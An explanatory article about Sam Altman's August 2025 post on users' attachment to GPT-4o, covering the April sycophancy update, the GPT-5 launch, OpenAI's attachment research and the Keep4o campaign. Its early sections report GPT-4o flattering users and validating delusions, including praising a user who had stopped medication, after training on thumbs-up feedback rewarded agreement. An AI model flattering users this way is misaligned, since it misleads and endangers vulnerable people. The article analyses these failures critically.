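# Sam Altman's August 2025 post on users' attachment to ChatGPT models

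## Why did OpenAI remove GPT-4o and then bring it back?

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched a new family of models, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o, the model behind most people's ChatGPT conversations for more than a year. Users protested, some as if they were grieving, and within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised paying subscribers that they could have the old model back. On 10 August he responded to the protests in a long post on X about the attachment some people had formed to particular versions of ChatGPT. The post also mentioned an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew because it made the model flatter users so heavily.

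### GPT-4o as the default model

ChatGPT is a website and an app. Its replies come from a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, which runs on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI can change the model behind the chat window at any time, and users have no copy of the old one. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* points out that with software installed on their own computers, people who disliked a new version could keep running the old one. OpenAI calls removing a model from ChatGPT "retirement" or sometimes "deprecation".

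OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Subscribers and free users both got it, but ChatGPT switched free users to the older GPT-3.5 once they reached a message limit, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*. ChatGPT had more than a hundred million weekly users then and about 700 million by August 2025. GPT-4o was the default model during nearly all of that growth. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) counts 451 days with GPT-4o as the default, longer than any other model except possibly the original, which the count leaves out.

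OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o during that time, and its *Model Release Notes* list a series of changes under the same name. In August 2024 the company wrote that users tended to prefer the latest version, but that it could not yet say exactly how the replies differed. In January 2025 GPT-4o began to use more emoji, and in March OpenAI described it as more intuitive, creative and collaborative. People who felt they knew GPT-4o had therefore been talking to a series of slightly different models, each of which OpenAI chose partly by what users liked.

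### The April 2025 update

That method failed publicly in the last week of April 2025. On April 25, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that its release notes presented as modest: better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes to how the model responded. Users soon posted screenshots of extravagant praise. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes one in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and GPT-4o answered, "That's incredibly powerful." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a worse case, in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

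This is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer explanation of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, is unusually specific about where a chatbot's personality comes from.

OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning: the model writes replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several "reward signals", including whether the answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published document on how its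 models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the final model behaves.

The April update added a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, combined with other changes to memory and training data, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when the company tested it alone.

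Before the update launched, the results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the A/B results, and later called this "the wrong call".

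In a New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees described a candidate version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it anyway. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, people who had tried the model had doubts and OpenAI gave more weight to favourable user data.

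OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Altman had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the change in personality, but the company reversed only the most recent one. The GPT-4o that people used until August was probably less sycophantic than the April version, but there is little reason to think the sycophancy was gone.

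In the same account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality or behaviour as grounds for blocking its launch, and to tell users about even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models. It said one of its biggest lessons was that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

### The statement of 4 August

Three months later, and three days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI returned to the subject in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). This time it went beyond flattery and wrote that there had been instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It called these instances rare but gave no figure.

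As one remedy, ChatGPT began that day to show a pop-up during long sessions asking whether it was a good time for a break, with a button to keep chatting. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT would soon stop giving direct answers to questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, and would instead help the user weigh the decision. The company had worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on ways to evaluate long conversations, and was setting up an advisory group on mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction.

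The statement also said that OpenAI judged its success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people got what they came for, but that the company did track whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. That measure is awkward to rely on because, if the employees' account of HH is right, daily return helped make the sycophantic version look like the best candidate in April.

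### The launch of GPT-5, day by day

Until 7 August, paying users chose from a menu of models with names like GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high, which many found baffling. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that a lot of people stayed on GPT-4o and so never saw what the newer models could do. GPT-5 was meant to end this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a "router" that sends each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length, depending on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the tools it requires and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this".

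OpenAI also deliberately made the new model cooler in manner, describing it as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o and sparing with emoji. On prompts designed to draw out flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The company acknowledged that cutting sycophancy can make users less satisfied, but said that gains elsewhere made up for it. OpenAI may well have set out to reduce some of the qualities that people would miss in GPT-4o.

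OpenAI's notes for the day listed eight older models, including GPT-4o, that would disappear from an account as soon as it received GPT-5. Conversations begun with GPT-4o would reopen in GPT-5. Willison wrote that there was "no deprecation period at all". Wu recounts that OpenAI even had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

The abrupt loss of GPT-4o mainly affected free users and subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. Subscribers to Pro, the $200-a-month plan, could still use it, 9to5Mac (2025) reported. Enterprise and education customers would keep the older models for 60 days, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through the API, the interface for building OpenAI's models into other programs.

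OpenAI gave consumers no warning before removing GPT-4o. Over dinner with reporters the following week, Altman conceded that the company had "screwed some things up". According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, OpenAI had assumed that just about everyone would be happy with an upgrade, and had not considered the bonds that some users had formed with GPT-4o. Yet in its statement of 4 August, the company had itself raised emotional dependency in connection with that model. In its launch post, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a better product that made the other models unnecessary. It did not present the removal as a safety measure.

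Complaints filled Reddit's ChatGPT forum almost immediately. Some of the anger arose because the router broke down for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem, in Altman's words, "way dumber". MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) reported that other users objected to short replies and to how quickly they ran into usage limits. People who had given each model its own job had a practical complaint. "What kind of corporation deletes a workflow of 8 models overnight", asked one who had cancelled a subscription, in a comment that The Verge collected and Daring Fireball reproduced. Another user in the same collection, who had thought of GPT-4o as a best friend, wrote, "Now it's just gone, feels like someone died."

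The same person often made both kinds of complaint. One commenter whom Willison quotes relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, role-play and "emotional nuance", and found that GPT-5 handled these differently enough to disrupt their work. Willison also cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who had discussed the 4 August statement on TikTok. Fiesler saw good reasons for a chatbot to be more careful with life advice, but noted that losing that help without warning could be a shock to someone who already relies on it.

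On Friday 8 August, Altman promised that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus users and watch usage to decide how long to support it. Willison (2025) copied the promise from Reddit at noon Pacific time that day, six minutes after Altman posted it in a reply that included the words "ok, we hear you all on 4o". Willison also preserved a post on X, dated 8 August, with the same promise. Two other sources give later dates. ASCII.jp (2025), a Japanese technology site, gives the 9th, probably because of time zones, since noon in California is four o'clock the next morning in Tokyo. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* gives Sunday the 10th. It reports the promise together with an increase in GPT-5's usage limits, and may have merged two announcements.

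This first concession was limited, since subscribers had to turn on a setting for "legacy" models to see GPT-4o in their menu, and OpenAI promised to watch usage without saying how long the model would stay. In a second post on the 8th, Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued certain things about GPT-4o. By the 9th, GPT-5 had reached all Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and Altman was saying that no single model suits everyone and that OpenAI would make GPT-5 "warmer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025).

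Altman published the long post on attachment the next day, after he had promised to bring the model back. In it he said that suddenly removing models people depended on was a mistake.

On 12 August OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the model menu by default for all paying users. They could also turn on a setting to show several other old models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.5 remained limited to Pro subscribers because it took so much computing power to run. VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever did remove GPT-4o. Free users did not get the model back.

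The only remedy for them was a change to GPT-5. On 15 August OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer, after complaints that it was too reserved and professional. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start" as examples. The company said that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy over the previous personality, and that making a model warm without making it sycophantic was an unsolved research problem.

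OpenAI (2026) later said it brought GPT-4o back because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

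## What did Altman's post say, and which of its claims were disputed?

Altman opened his post of 10 August by writing that the attachment some people felt to specific AI models seemed "different and stronger" than the attachment people had formed to earlier kinds of technology. He then conceded, in brackets, that suddenly removing old models that users depended on "in their workflows" had been a mistake. This admission covered people who had lost a tool for their work, but Altman did not say whether OpenAI had wronged those who felt they had lost a friend. The full text of the post is in timkellogg.me's *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*.

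The comparison with earlier technology is plausible, but Altman gave no evidence for it. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, noted that some users react badly to any change, and that a few are still angry about Apple turning the logo on its laptop lids 24 years ago, but he found some of the reactions to GPT-5 "something altogether new". People had strong feelings for chatbots before Altman's post. Replika's former head of AI says in the New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times that around 2020 many users of the app, which creates AI friends and then ran on OpenAI's technology, fell in love with their companions. Casey Newton recounts in Platformer that about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral on 2 August 2025 for Claude 3, a family of models that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had retired.

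Altman wrote that OpenAI had been closely tracking this attachment for "the past year or so", and that it had received little mainstream attention except when the company released the sycophantic update in April. He described the post as his current thinking and not yet an official OpenAI position.

Altman wrote that people had used technology, including AI, in self-destructive ways, and that OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to reinforce the delusions of a user in a mentally fragile state. In his view, most users could tell fiction or role-play from real life, but "a small percentage cannot". He wrote that OpenAI valued users' freedom as a core principle and also felt responsible for how it introduced technology with new risks.

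Altman treated users who have trouble telling what is real as the easy case, writing that it is "pretty clear what to do". PC Gamer objected that this assumes the AI can recognise such users. An analysis that the New York Times published just before the post supports this objection. It covered 300 hours of conversation between ChatGPT and a man who briefly believed he had found a formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of mania and psychosis in the man's messages. Newton remarked that ChatGPT, if it noticed, said nothing about it.

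Altman was more worried about subtler harms. He expected many edge cases, and wrote that OpenAI generally planned to "treat adult users like adults", which would sometimes mean challenging them "to ensure they are getting what they really want". He thought it could be really good that many people used ChatGPT as a sort of therapist or life coach. The idea of people trusting it with their most important decisions made him "uneasy", although he wrote that this could be great and that billions of people might soon be talking to an AI in this way.

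### Altman's test for good and bad reliance

The most substantial part of the post is a test for telling good reliance on ChatGPT from bad that does not depend on hours of use. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be proud if people got good advice, made progress toward their own goals and became more satisfied with their lives over years, even if they relied on ChatGPT a lot. He wrote that it would be bad if users thought they felt better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudged them, without their knowing, away from their longer-term well-being "(however they define it)", or if they wanted to use it less and felt unable to.

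In an invented example, Ana and Ben each talk to ChatGPT for two hours every evening. Ana is retraining as a nurse, and ChatGPT quizzes her, helps plan her week and talks her through bad days. After a year she has passed her exams and is happier with her life, and when her sister comes to stay she doesn't open the app for a week. Ben has moved to a new city and wants to make friends. He tells ChatGPT how lonely he is, gets a kind answer and goes to bed calmer, but after a while he stops going to the climbing club where he had started to get to know people. In spring he decides to cut down to two evenings a week and finds he can't. By Altman's test, Ana's reliance is good and Ben's is bad on both counts.

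OpenAI could hardly distinguish Ana from Ben using ordinary usage data, since both come back every day and both might well press the thumbs-up button. ChatGPT's new break reminder would not help either, because it is based on the length of a session. OpenAI would have to know what each of them had wanted from the year.

Altman's test is difficult to apply here because it lets users define their own well-being, but the harm he described is one that they do not notice. Someone else therefore has to notice when Ben is falling short of the standard he set. Suppose Ben now says that he has changed his mind, and that a quiet evening with ChatGPT is all he wants. He may have reconsidered his goals, or months of soothing conversation may have changed them, and the post offers no way to tell which. If ChatGPT pushes back, it would put the goal of having friends that he set in January ahead of the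 comfort he wants tonight. That is easy to defend if he asked it to hold him to his plan, but much harder if OpenAI inferred from his chats what he "really" wants.

It also matters a lot what pushing back involves. If a chatbot tells Ben to go climbing, he can ignore the advice. Altman's word "ensure" suggests something stronger, which could include changing a model's personality or taking the model away.

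OpenAI's staff had a similar argument in 2020, when Replika began charging for erotic messages and distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. According to the investigation in Khaleej Times, some employees thought letting Replika use OpenAI's technology was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Altman includes both positions in his post but does not say which takes priority when they conflict.

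The other half of the test, being free to use ChatGPT less, is easier to apply because it depends only on what the user says they want. But MIT researchers later found that GPT-5 still had trouble responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots, although it had improved a lot in simulated mental health crises.

Altman proposed better measurement. He wrote that ChatGPT can ask people how they are doing with their short- and long-term goals, and that OpenAI can explain complicated issues to its models, which the makers of earlier technology could not do. Salon (2025) described this ending as an abrupt return to Silicon Valley's usual optimism. OpenAI would learn more from asking about goals than from counting visits. But Ben believes that he feels better, so he would probably say so, and the questions would come from the same product whose effects are in question.

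### OpenAI's research on attachment

Altman's claim that OpenAI had been looking into attachment for about a year is broadly accurate. The company's first study grew out of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, which it demonstrated in May 2024. External testers thanked the talking chatbot more often, and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI's safety researchers worked with the MIT Media Lab to gather data that autumn, and published the results in March 2025.

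Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, combined a survey with an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations. They compared a random sample of voice-mode users with "power users", meaning anyone who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on some day. In mid-November 2024, 4,076 people from the two groups answered a short questionnaire. One question was whether they would be upset if ChatGPT's "personality" changed significantly. OpenAI asked this nearly nine months before it released GPT-5 and made a very similar change overnight. Both groups appeared sensitive to such changes, power users slightly more so, though only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend. The respondents were all volunteers who used voice mode, so they do not represent ChatGPT's users in general.

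The researchers had a language model answer simple questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking comfort or the chatbot used a pet name, so that staff didn't have to read them. Among about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never showed any given sign of emotional involvement. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people. This fits Altman's claim that a small group is affected, but the sample included only unusually heavy users, so it gives no estimate for everyone else.

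*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the month-long study, which was a randomised trial. Of the 2,539 people who joined, 981 completed it. Participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires covered loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", which means compulsive use with harmful consequences.

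People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, with more problematic use. The link was fairly weak, at least for social contact. Time spent had a correlation of -0.217 with the change in socialising, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation between participants. For the same time spent, voice users did somewhat better than text users, but this advantage faded with heavy use. The New York Times' summary that voice "didn't make a difference" is therefore too simple.

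Two other results complicate the debate about GPT-4o. The expressive voice showed more affection, but participants did not consistently respond with more emotion, so a warmer chatbot did not necessarily make users more attached. Heavy use was also more strongly associated with dependence among participants assigned impersonal topics than among those who chose their own. Losing a workflow may be harder to distinguish from losing a friend than Altman's wording implies.

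The trial cannot show that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Lonely people may have talked more, and those who socialised less at the start did use ChatGPT slightly more. On average, participants became a little less lonely and socialised a little less, but everyone used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to rule out the season as the cause of both changes. The trial also lasted only four weeks, while Altman wanted to judge life satisfaction over years, and the researchers did not test the effect of taking away a familiar model.

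One idea that came out of the study was to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. The New York Times reported that the safety researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team for it. According to three employees who spoke to the newspaper, some of their colleagues objected that the study had too few participants and a design that lacked rigour. The idea stalled until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users, and the reminder appeared six days before Altman's post. A reminder that users can dismiss with one click hardly needed as much proof as a claim that ChatGPT causes loneliness, for which the doubts about the study were reasonable.

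Given this history, the post's claim that OpenAI had been "closely tracking" users' attachment is generous. One of the researchers described the study as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find", because OpenAI had never examined its users' emotional attachment. In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

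An OpenAI employee who posts as roon gave a similar impression in response to Altman's post. In roon's words, "the long tail of GPT-4o interactions scares me", and strange things were going on "on a scale I didn't appreciate before the attempted deprecation". The employee had received quite a few private messages asking for GPT-4o's return, and found it "hair raising" that, in roon's view, GPT-4o itself had clearly written many of them. Another X user replied that GPT-4o hadn't written them, and that this was the scary thing. Neither could prove who wrote the messages, and one employee's inbox is weak evidence about a product with hundreds of millions of users. But roon's surprise suggests that whatever OpenAI had learned about attachment was not widely known inside the company.

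Altman's remark about mainstream attention holds up only in a narrow sense. Fortune covered the research within days in *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely* (Nolan, 2025). The New York Times ran an investigation in June, and on the weekend of the post the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that found dozens of cases of delusional claims. Most of this coverage was about loneliness or delusion, and much less of it was about people's attachment to a particular model.

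### What commentators objected to

Altman's phrase about what users "really want" invites a charge of paternalism, and OpenAI was already sensitive to that charge. In February 2025 the company had relaxed its Model Spec's rules on sexual and violent content, a change it described as a move away from "AI paternalism" (Fortune, 2025). Supporters of Keep4o, the user campaign against GPT-4o's removal, later told Fortune they were worried about OpenAI sending them to GPT-5 "without consent or notification". Their complaint is strongest when the intervention is hidden, because adults can't argue with pushback they don't know about. Newton advised giving users control where possible and otherwise telling them which model is answering, and also wanted AI companies to give several months' notice before removing a model, unless there was a risk of catastrophic harm.

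Others thought Altman was criticizing a dependence that OpenAI had created. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* (2025) accused him of "preaching from the rafters while benefiting from the chaos". The New York Times investigation provides evidence for this, describing how OpenAI's Model Behavior team had, over the years, turned ChatGPT from a "prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI and worried about Replika in 2020, told the newspaper that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* (2025) added that by restoring GPT-4o only for subscribers, OpenAI had left many vulnerable users "in the lurch".

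Altman denied that OpenAI was chasing engagement. At his dinner with reporters on 14 August, he predicted that some AI companies would design their products to hold people's attention, since that was the easiest way for lagging companies to catch up. "We are not going to do that," he said, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), and he called the practice "really bad". OpenAI's record is mixed. It made GPT-5 less flattering at the risk of making users less satisfied, which a company interested only in engagement would probably not have done. But it also approved the April update after tests in which people liked the new version.

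Gruber worried about the attachment itself. "These people need help", he wrote of users who mourned GPT-4o as a partner, and he did not think a chatbot could provide it. He assumed that such cases were uncommon, but noted that even a small fraction of a percent of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. He also wondered how different they were from the millions of lonely people with video-game addictions. TechRadar went further and took Altman's "small percentage" to mean the users who had dominated Reddit's ChatGPT forums that week. But Altman was referring to people who cannot tell fiction from reality, and someone can miss GPT-4o badly while knowing that it is a program. One user in the same article credited GPT-4o with saving their life after their best friend died and a relationship ended. That user's reliance might even have been good by Altman's test.

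### Altman's other remarks in August

Altman sounded more sympathetic in an interview with Cleo Abram for the podcast *Huge Conversations*. He was pleased that ChatGPT had become "less of a yes man", but found it "heartbreaking" that some users wanted the old behaviour back because nobody in their lives had ever supported them. Some told OpenAI that the old behaviour had been great for their mental health, though they could see why it had been bad for other people's. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman revealed the heartbreaking truth behind its users’ attachment* presents this as Altman's explanation of the attachment to GPT-4o, although he was talking about changes to ChatGPT's tone and did not mention the model's removal. The article also quotes him saying it "feels really bad" to him that some young people say they can't make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything and will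 do whatever it says.

At the dinner he was more detached. He summed up the complaints about the launch as "You took away my friend. You're horrible. I need it back", and when a reporter asked whether he himself had felt any grief for GPT-4o, he answered, "I had not an ounce of that." He also restated the post's compromise between freedom and protection, saying OpenAI would try to let people use ChatGPT the way they wanted, but not to the point where those with "really fragile mental states get exploited accidentally". He mocked companies that were building "Japanese anime sex bots" and promised that OpenAI would not build them.

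Altman gave one estimate of scale, that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). He did not explain how OpenAI had arrived at it. One per cent of 700 million weekly users would be 7 million people, and 0.1% would be 700,000. According to Barchart, he distinguished people who felt they had a relationship with ChatGPT from the hundreds of millions who had got used to its supportive manner. His estimate leaves out this much larger group, but the subtler harms that worried him most in the post could affect them too.

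## What were users attached to, and did OpenAI retire later models differently?

Researchers have studied the attachment to GPT-4o mainly through posts on X, most of them tagged #keep4o, which gave the Keep4o campaign its name. These posts give a good idea of what campaigners wanted, but they poorly represent ChatGPT's users as a whole.

### What people posted in August 2025

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected the 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts made with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of the posts expressed a relational attachment (treating GPT-4o as a friend or companion), 13% expressed a practical dependence, and 6% expressed both. Nearly 60% fitted none of the ten themes.

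The practical share is probably too high, because Lai's codebook counts "personal relevance", which covers feeling valued and understood, as practical. The researchers found that theme in 143 posts and productivity in only 55, or less than 4%. In that first week, people using the hashtag wrote far more about a companion than about a tool, so Altman's apology for disrupting "workflows" addressed the smaller group.

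Some users had named their companion and thought it could exist only in that one model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Lai suggests this is why so few posts described moving to another company's chatbot.

Lai also tested whether posts that complained about lost choice were more likely to claim rights. A program searched each post for phrases about losing a choice, from mild ones to coercive ones such as "forced" or "imposed", and separately for language about rights, such as consent. Of the 72 posts with explicit or coercive phrases, 30.6% also claimed rights, compared with 14.9% of the other 1,410. Such claims were about twice as common in the first group (a risk ratio of 2.05, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.42 to 2.97), and chance alone is an unlikely explanation. For expressions of grief and friendship, the ratio was only 1.12, and its interval of 0.64 to 1.96 includes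 1, the ratio that would mean no difference.

The doubling comes entirely from 31 posts with coercive wording, 16 of which claimed rights. The 41 posts that described the loss of choice in plainer terms claimed rights no more often than the rest. Ten accounts wrote 28% of all the posts, so the 31 may come from very few people. The program also missed most of the posts that human readers took to be about lost choice. People angry enough to write "forced" may also be more likely to write about rights. Lai calls the result an association, but the paper's abstract describes the loss of choice as "a key catalyst" of the protest, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

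The reaction also differed between languages. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90% of them from X. Emotional attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, which contained more jokes, insults and criticism of how OpenAI ran its platform. Naito's explanation is that people in Japan tend to define themselves more through their relationships, but the study did not measure this. The method may also have widened the gap. Naito put each post in a single category and chose the more emotional one when the tone was ambiguous, which happened more often with the Japanese posts.

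### The campaign after August

Users kept posting with the Keep4o hashtag after OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to subscribers. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, written by 6,270 people in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu then used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts according to rules Wu wrote.

About 40% of the posts that made sense on their own gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Of these, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 31% mentioned the model's manner or the quality of its replies. Another 29% cited users' rights, 28% argued that nothing else could adequately replace the model, and 11% cited personalised help or a shared history of working together. A post could count under two headings.

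In 46% of the posts that contained a demand, campaigners asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and in 42% they asked for access to GPT-4o. In about a fifth, they objected to interventions in the model's behaviour, including safety routing, in which ChatGPT sends a sensitive message to a different model from the one the user picked. They asked for compensation or similar redress in barely 1%.

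Wu's percentages are shares of posts, not of people, and the average author wrote almost ten posts. They also depend on how a language model classified short, often ironic messages. One person has rechecked the reasons in a sample of 200 posts and agreed moderately to well with the majority label from five language models, but nobody has yet checked the demands this way.

Some of the hostility came from inside OpenAI. On 6 November 2025 roon, the employee who had found users' messages about GPT-4o "hair raising" in August, wrote on X, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." An "aligned" model is one that reliably behaves as people intend. The post later disappeared. Wu says such remarks helped shape the dispute. About 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to GPT-4o's users being portrayed as addicted or delusional, or to their accounts being portrayed as fake.

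### Were the newer models colder?

Many campaigners complained that OpenAI's newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations, eight about mental health and six in which the user treated the chatbot as a companion. Each script contained ten messages from an imaginary user. They ran every script five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, and collected 2,100 replies. Another language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

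GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini had almost identical average empathy scores (8.73, 8.80 and 8.83), and the differences were not statistically significant. But GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). The largest gaps appeared within individual conversations. When a 17-year-old in one script began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In a script about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

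So the study neither supports nor refutes the complaint. All three models received the same instruction to "be warm", which may have removed some of the difference that users had noticed. Typical empathy scores were 9 out of 10, which left the judge little room to tell the models apart. Keeman and Keeman tested the models through the API, without ChatGPT's personality settings, and did not test the full GPT-5 or the GPT-5.2 that ChatGPT used by early 2026. No human rated the replies, and the scoring system belongs to a company that the first author founded.

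Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less predictable, and that people remembered its best moments. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it has no comparable following. The researchers attribute this to fewer people having used o4-mini for conversation, which is plausible but untested. A simpler possibility is that the scoring rules covered only part of what users meant by warmth, because they defined "empathy" as recognising and validating feelings. The tone did change, since OpenAI itself had described GPT-5 as less effusive than GPT-4o and made it warmer a week after launch.

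### Was the attachment unusually strong?

Altman called attachment to AI models "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. The posts give some support to "different", because people mourned one version of a general-purpose product while the product remained available, and some campaigned for months.

None of these studies can show that the attachment was stronger, because none measured how people felt about losing anything else. Lai cites research on two earlier chatbot cases: the closure of Soulmate, a companion app whose users spoke of deletion, departure or death, and a 2023 change to Replika that users felt had killed their companion. Naito rates attachment as high in both the Replika and GPT-4o cases and low when GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3.5, but these ratings are Naito's own judgement. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,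 2026), the psychiatrist Andrew Gerber was not surprised by the bonds with chatbots, since people also form strong feelings for cars and houses.

The studies provide even less evidence about ordinary users. People who didn't much mind moving to GPT-5 had no reason to post under #keep4o, and some who were distressed may have kept it private. People on X also write for an audience, and may exaggerate their grief or play it down. To test Altman's claim, researchers would need to survey a random sample of ChatGPT users before and after a model disappeared, and ask people losing other products the same questions.

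### The second removal of GPT-4o

Altman made the promise on X on 12 August 2025, in a post Willison quoted: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." An OpenAI executive also said the company would retire old models on a schedule in future, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*.

OpenAI made this a general commitment in *GPT‑5.1* (2025), its 12 November announcement of a new model. GPT-5 would stay available to subscribers for three months so that they could compare the two models and adapt at their own pace. OpenAI would announce later retirements clearly and with "plenty of advance notice". It also said that the timetable for GPT-5 did not affect other old models.

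On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. GPT-5 also left on 13 February. Subscribers had three months' notice for GPT-5 but 15 days for GPT-4o, the model Altman's promise was about. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task.

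Fifteen days' notice was clearly better than none, but it is hard to call it "plenty". OpenAI had known since August how strongly some people would react, and it did not present the retirement as urgent for safety. It wrote that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered a better personality, more support for creative work, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also wanted to focus on the models most people used. Neither reason obviously required a date in mid-February rather than, say, the end of April.

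### How many people still used GPT-4o?

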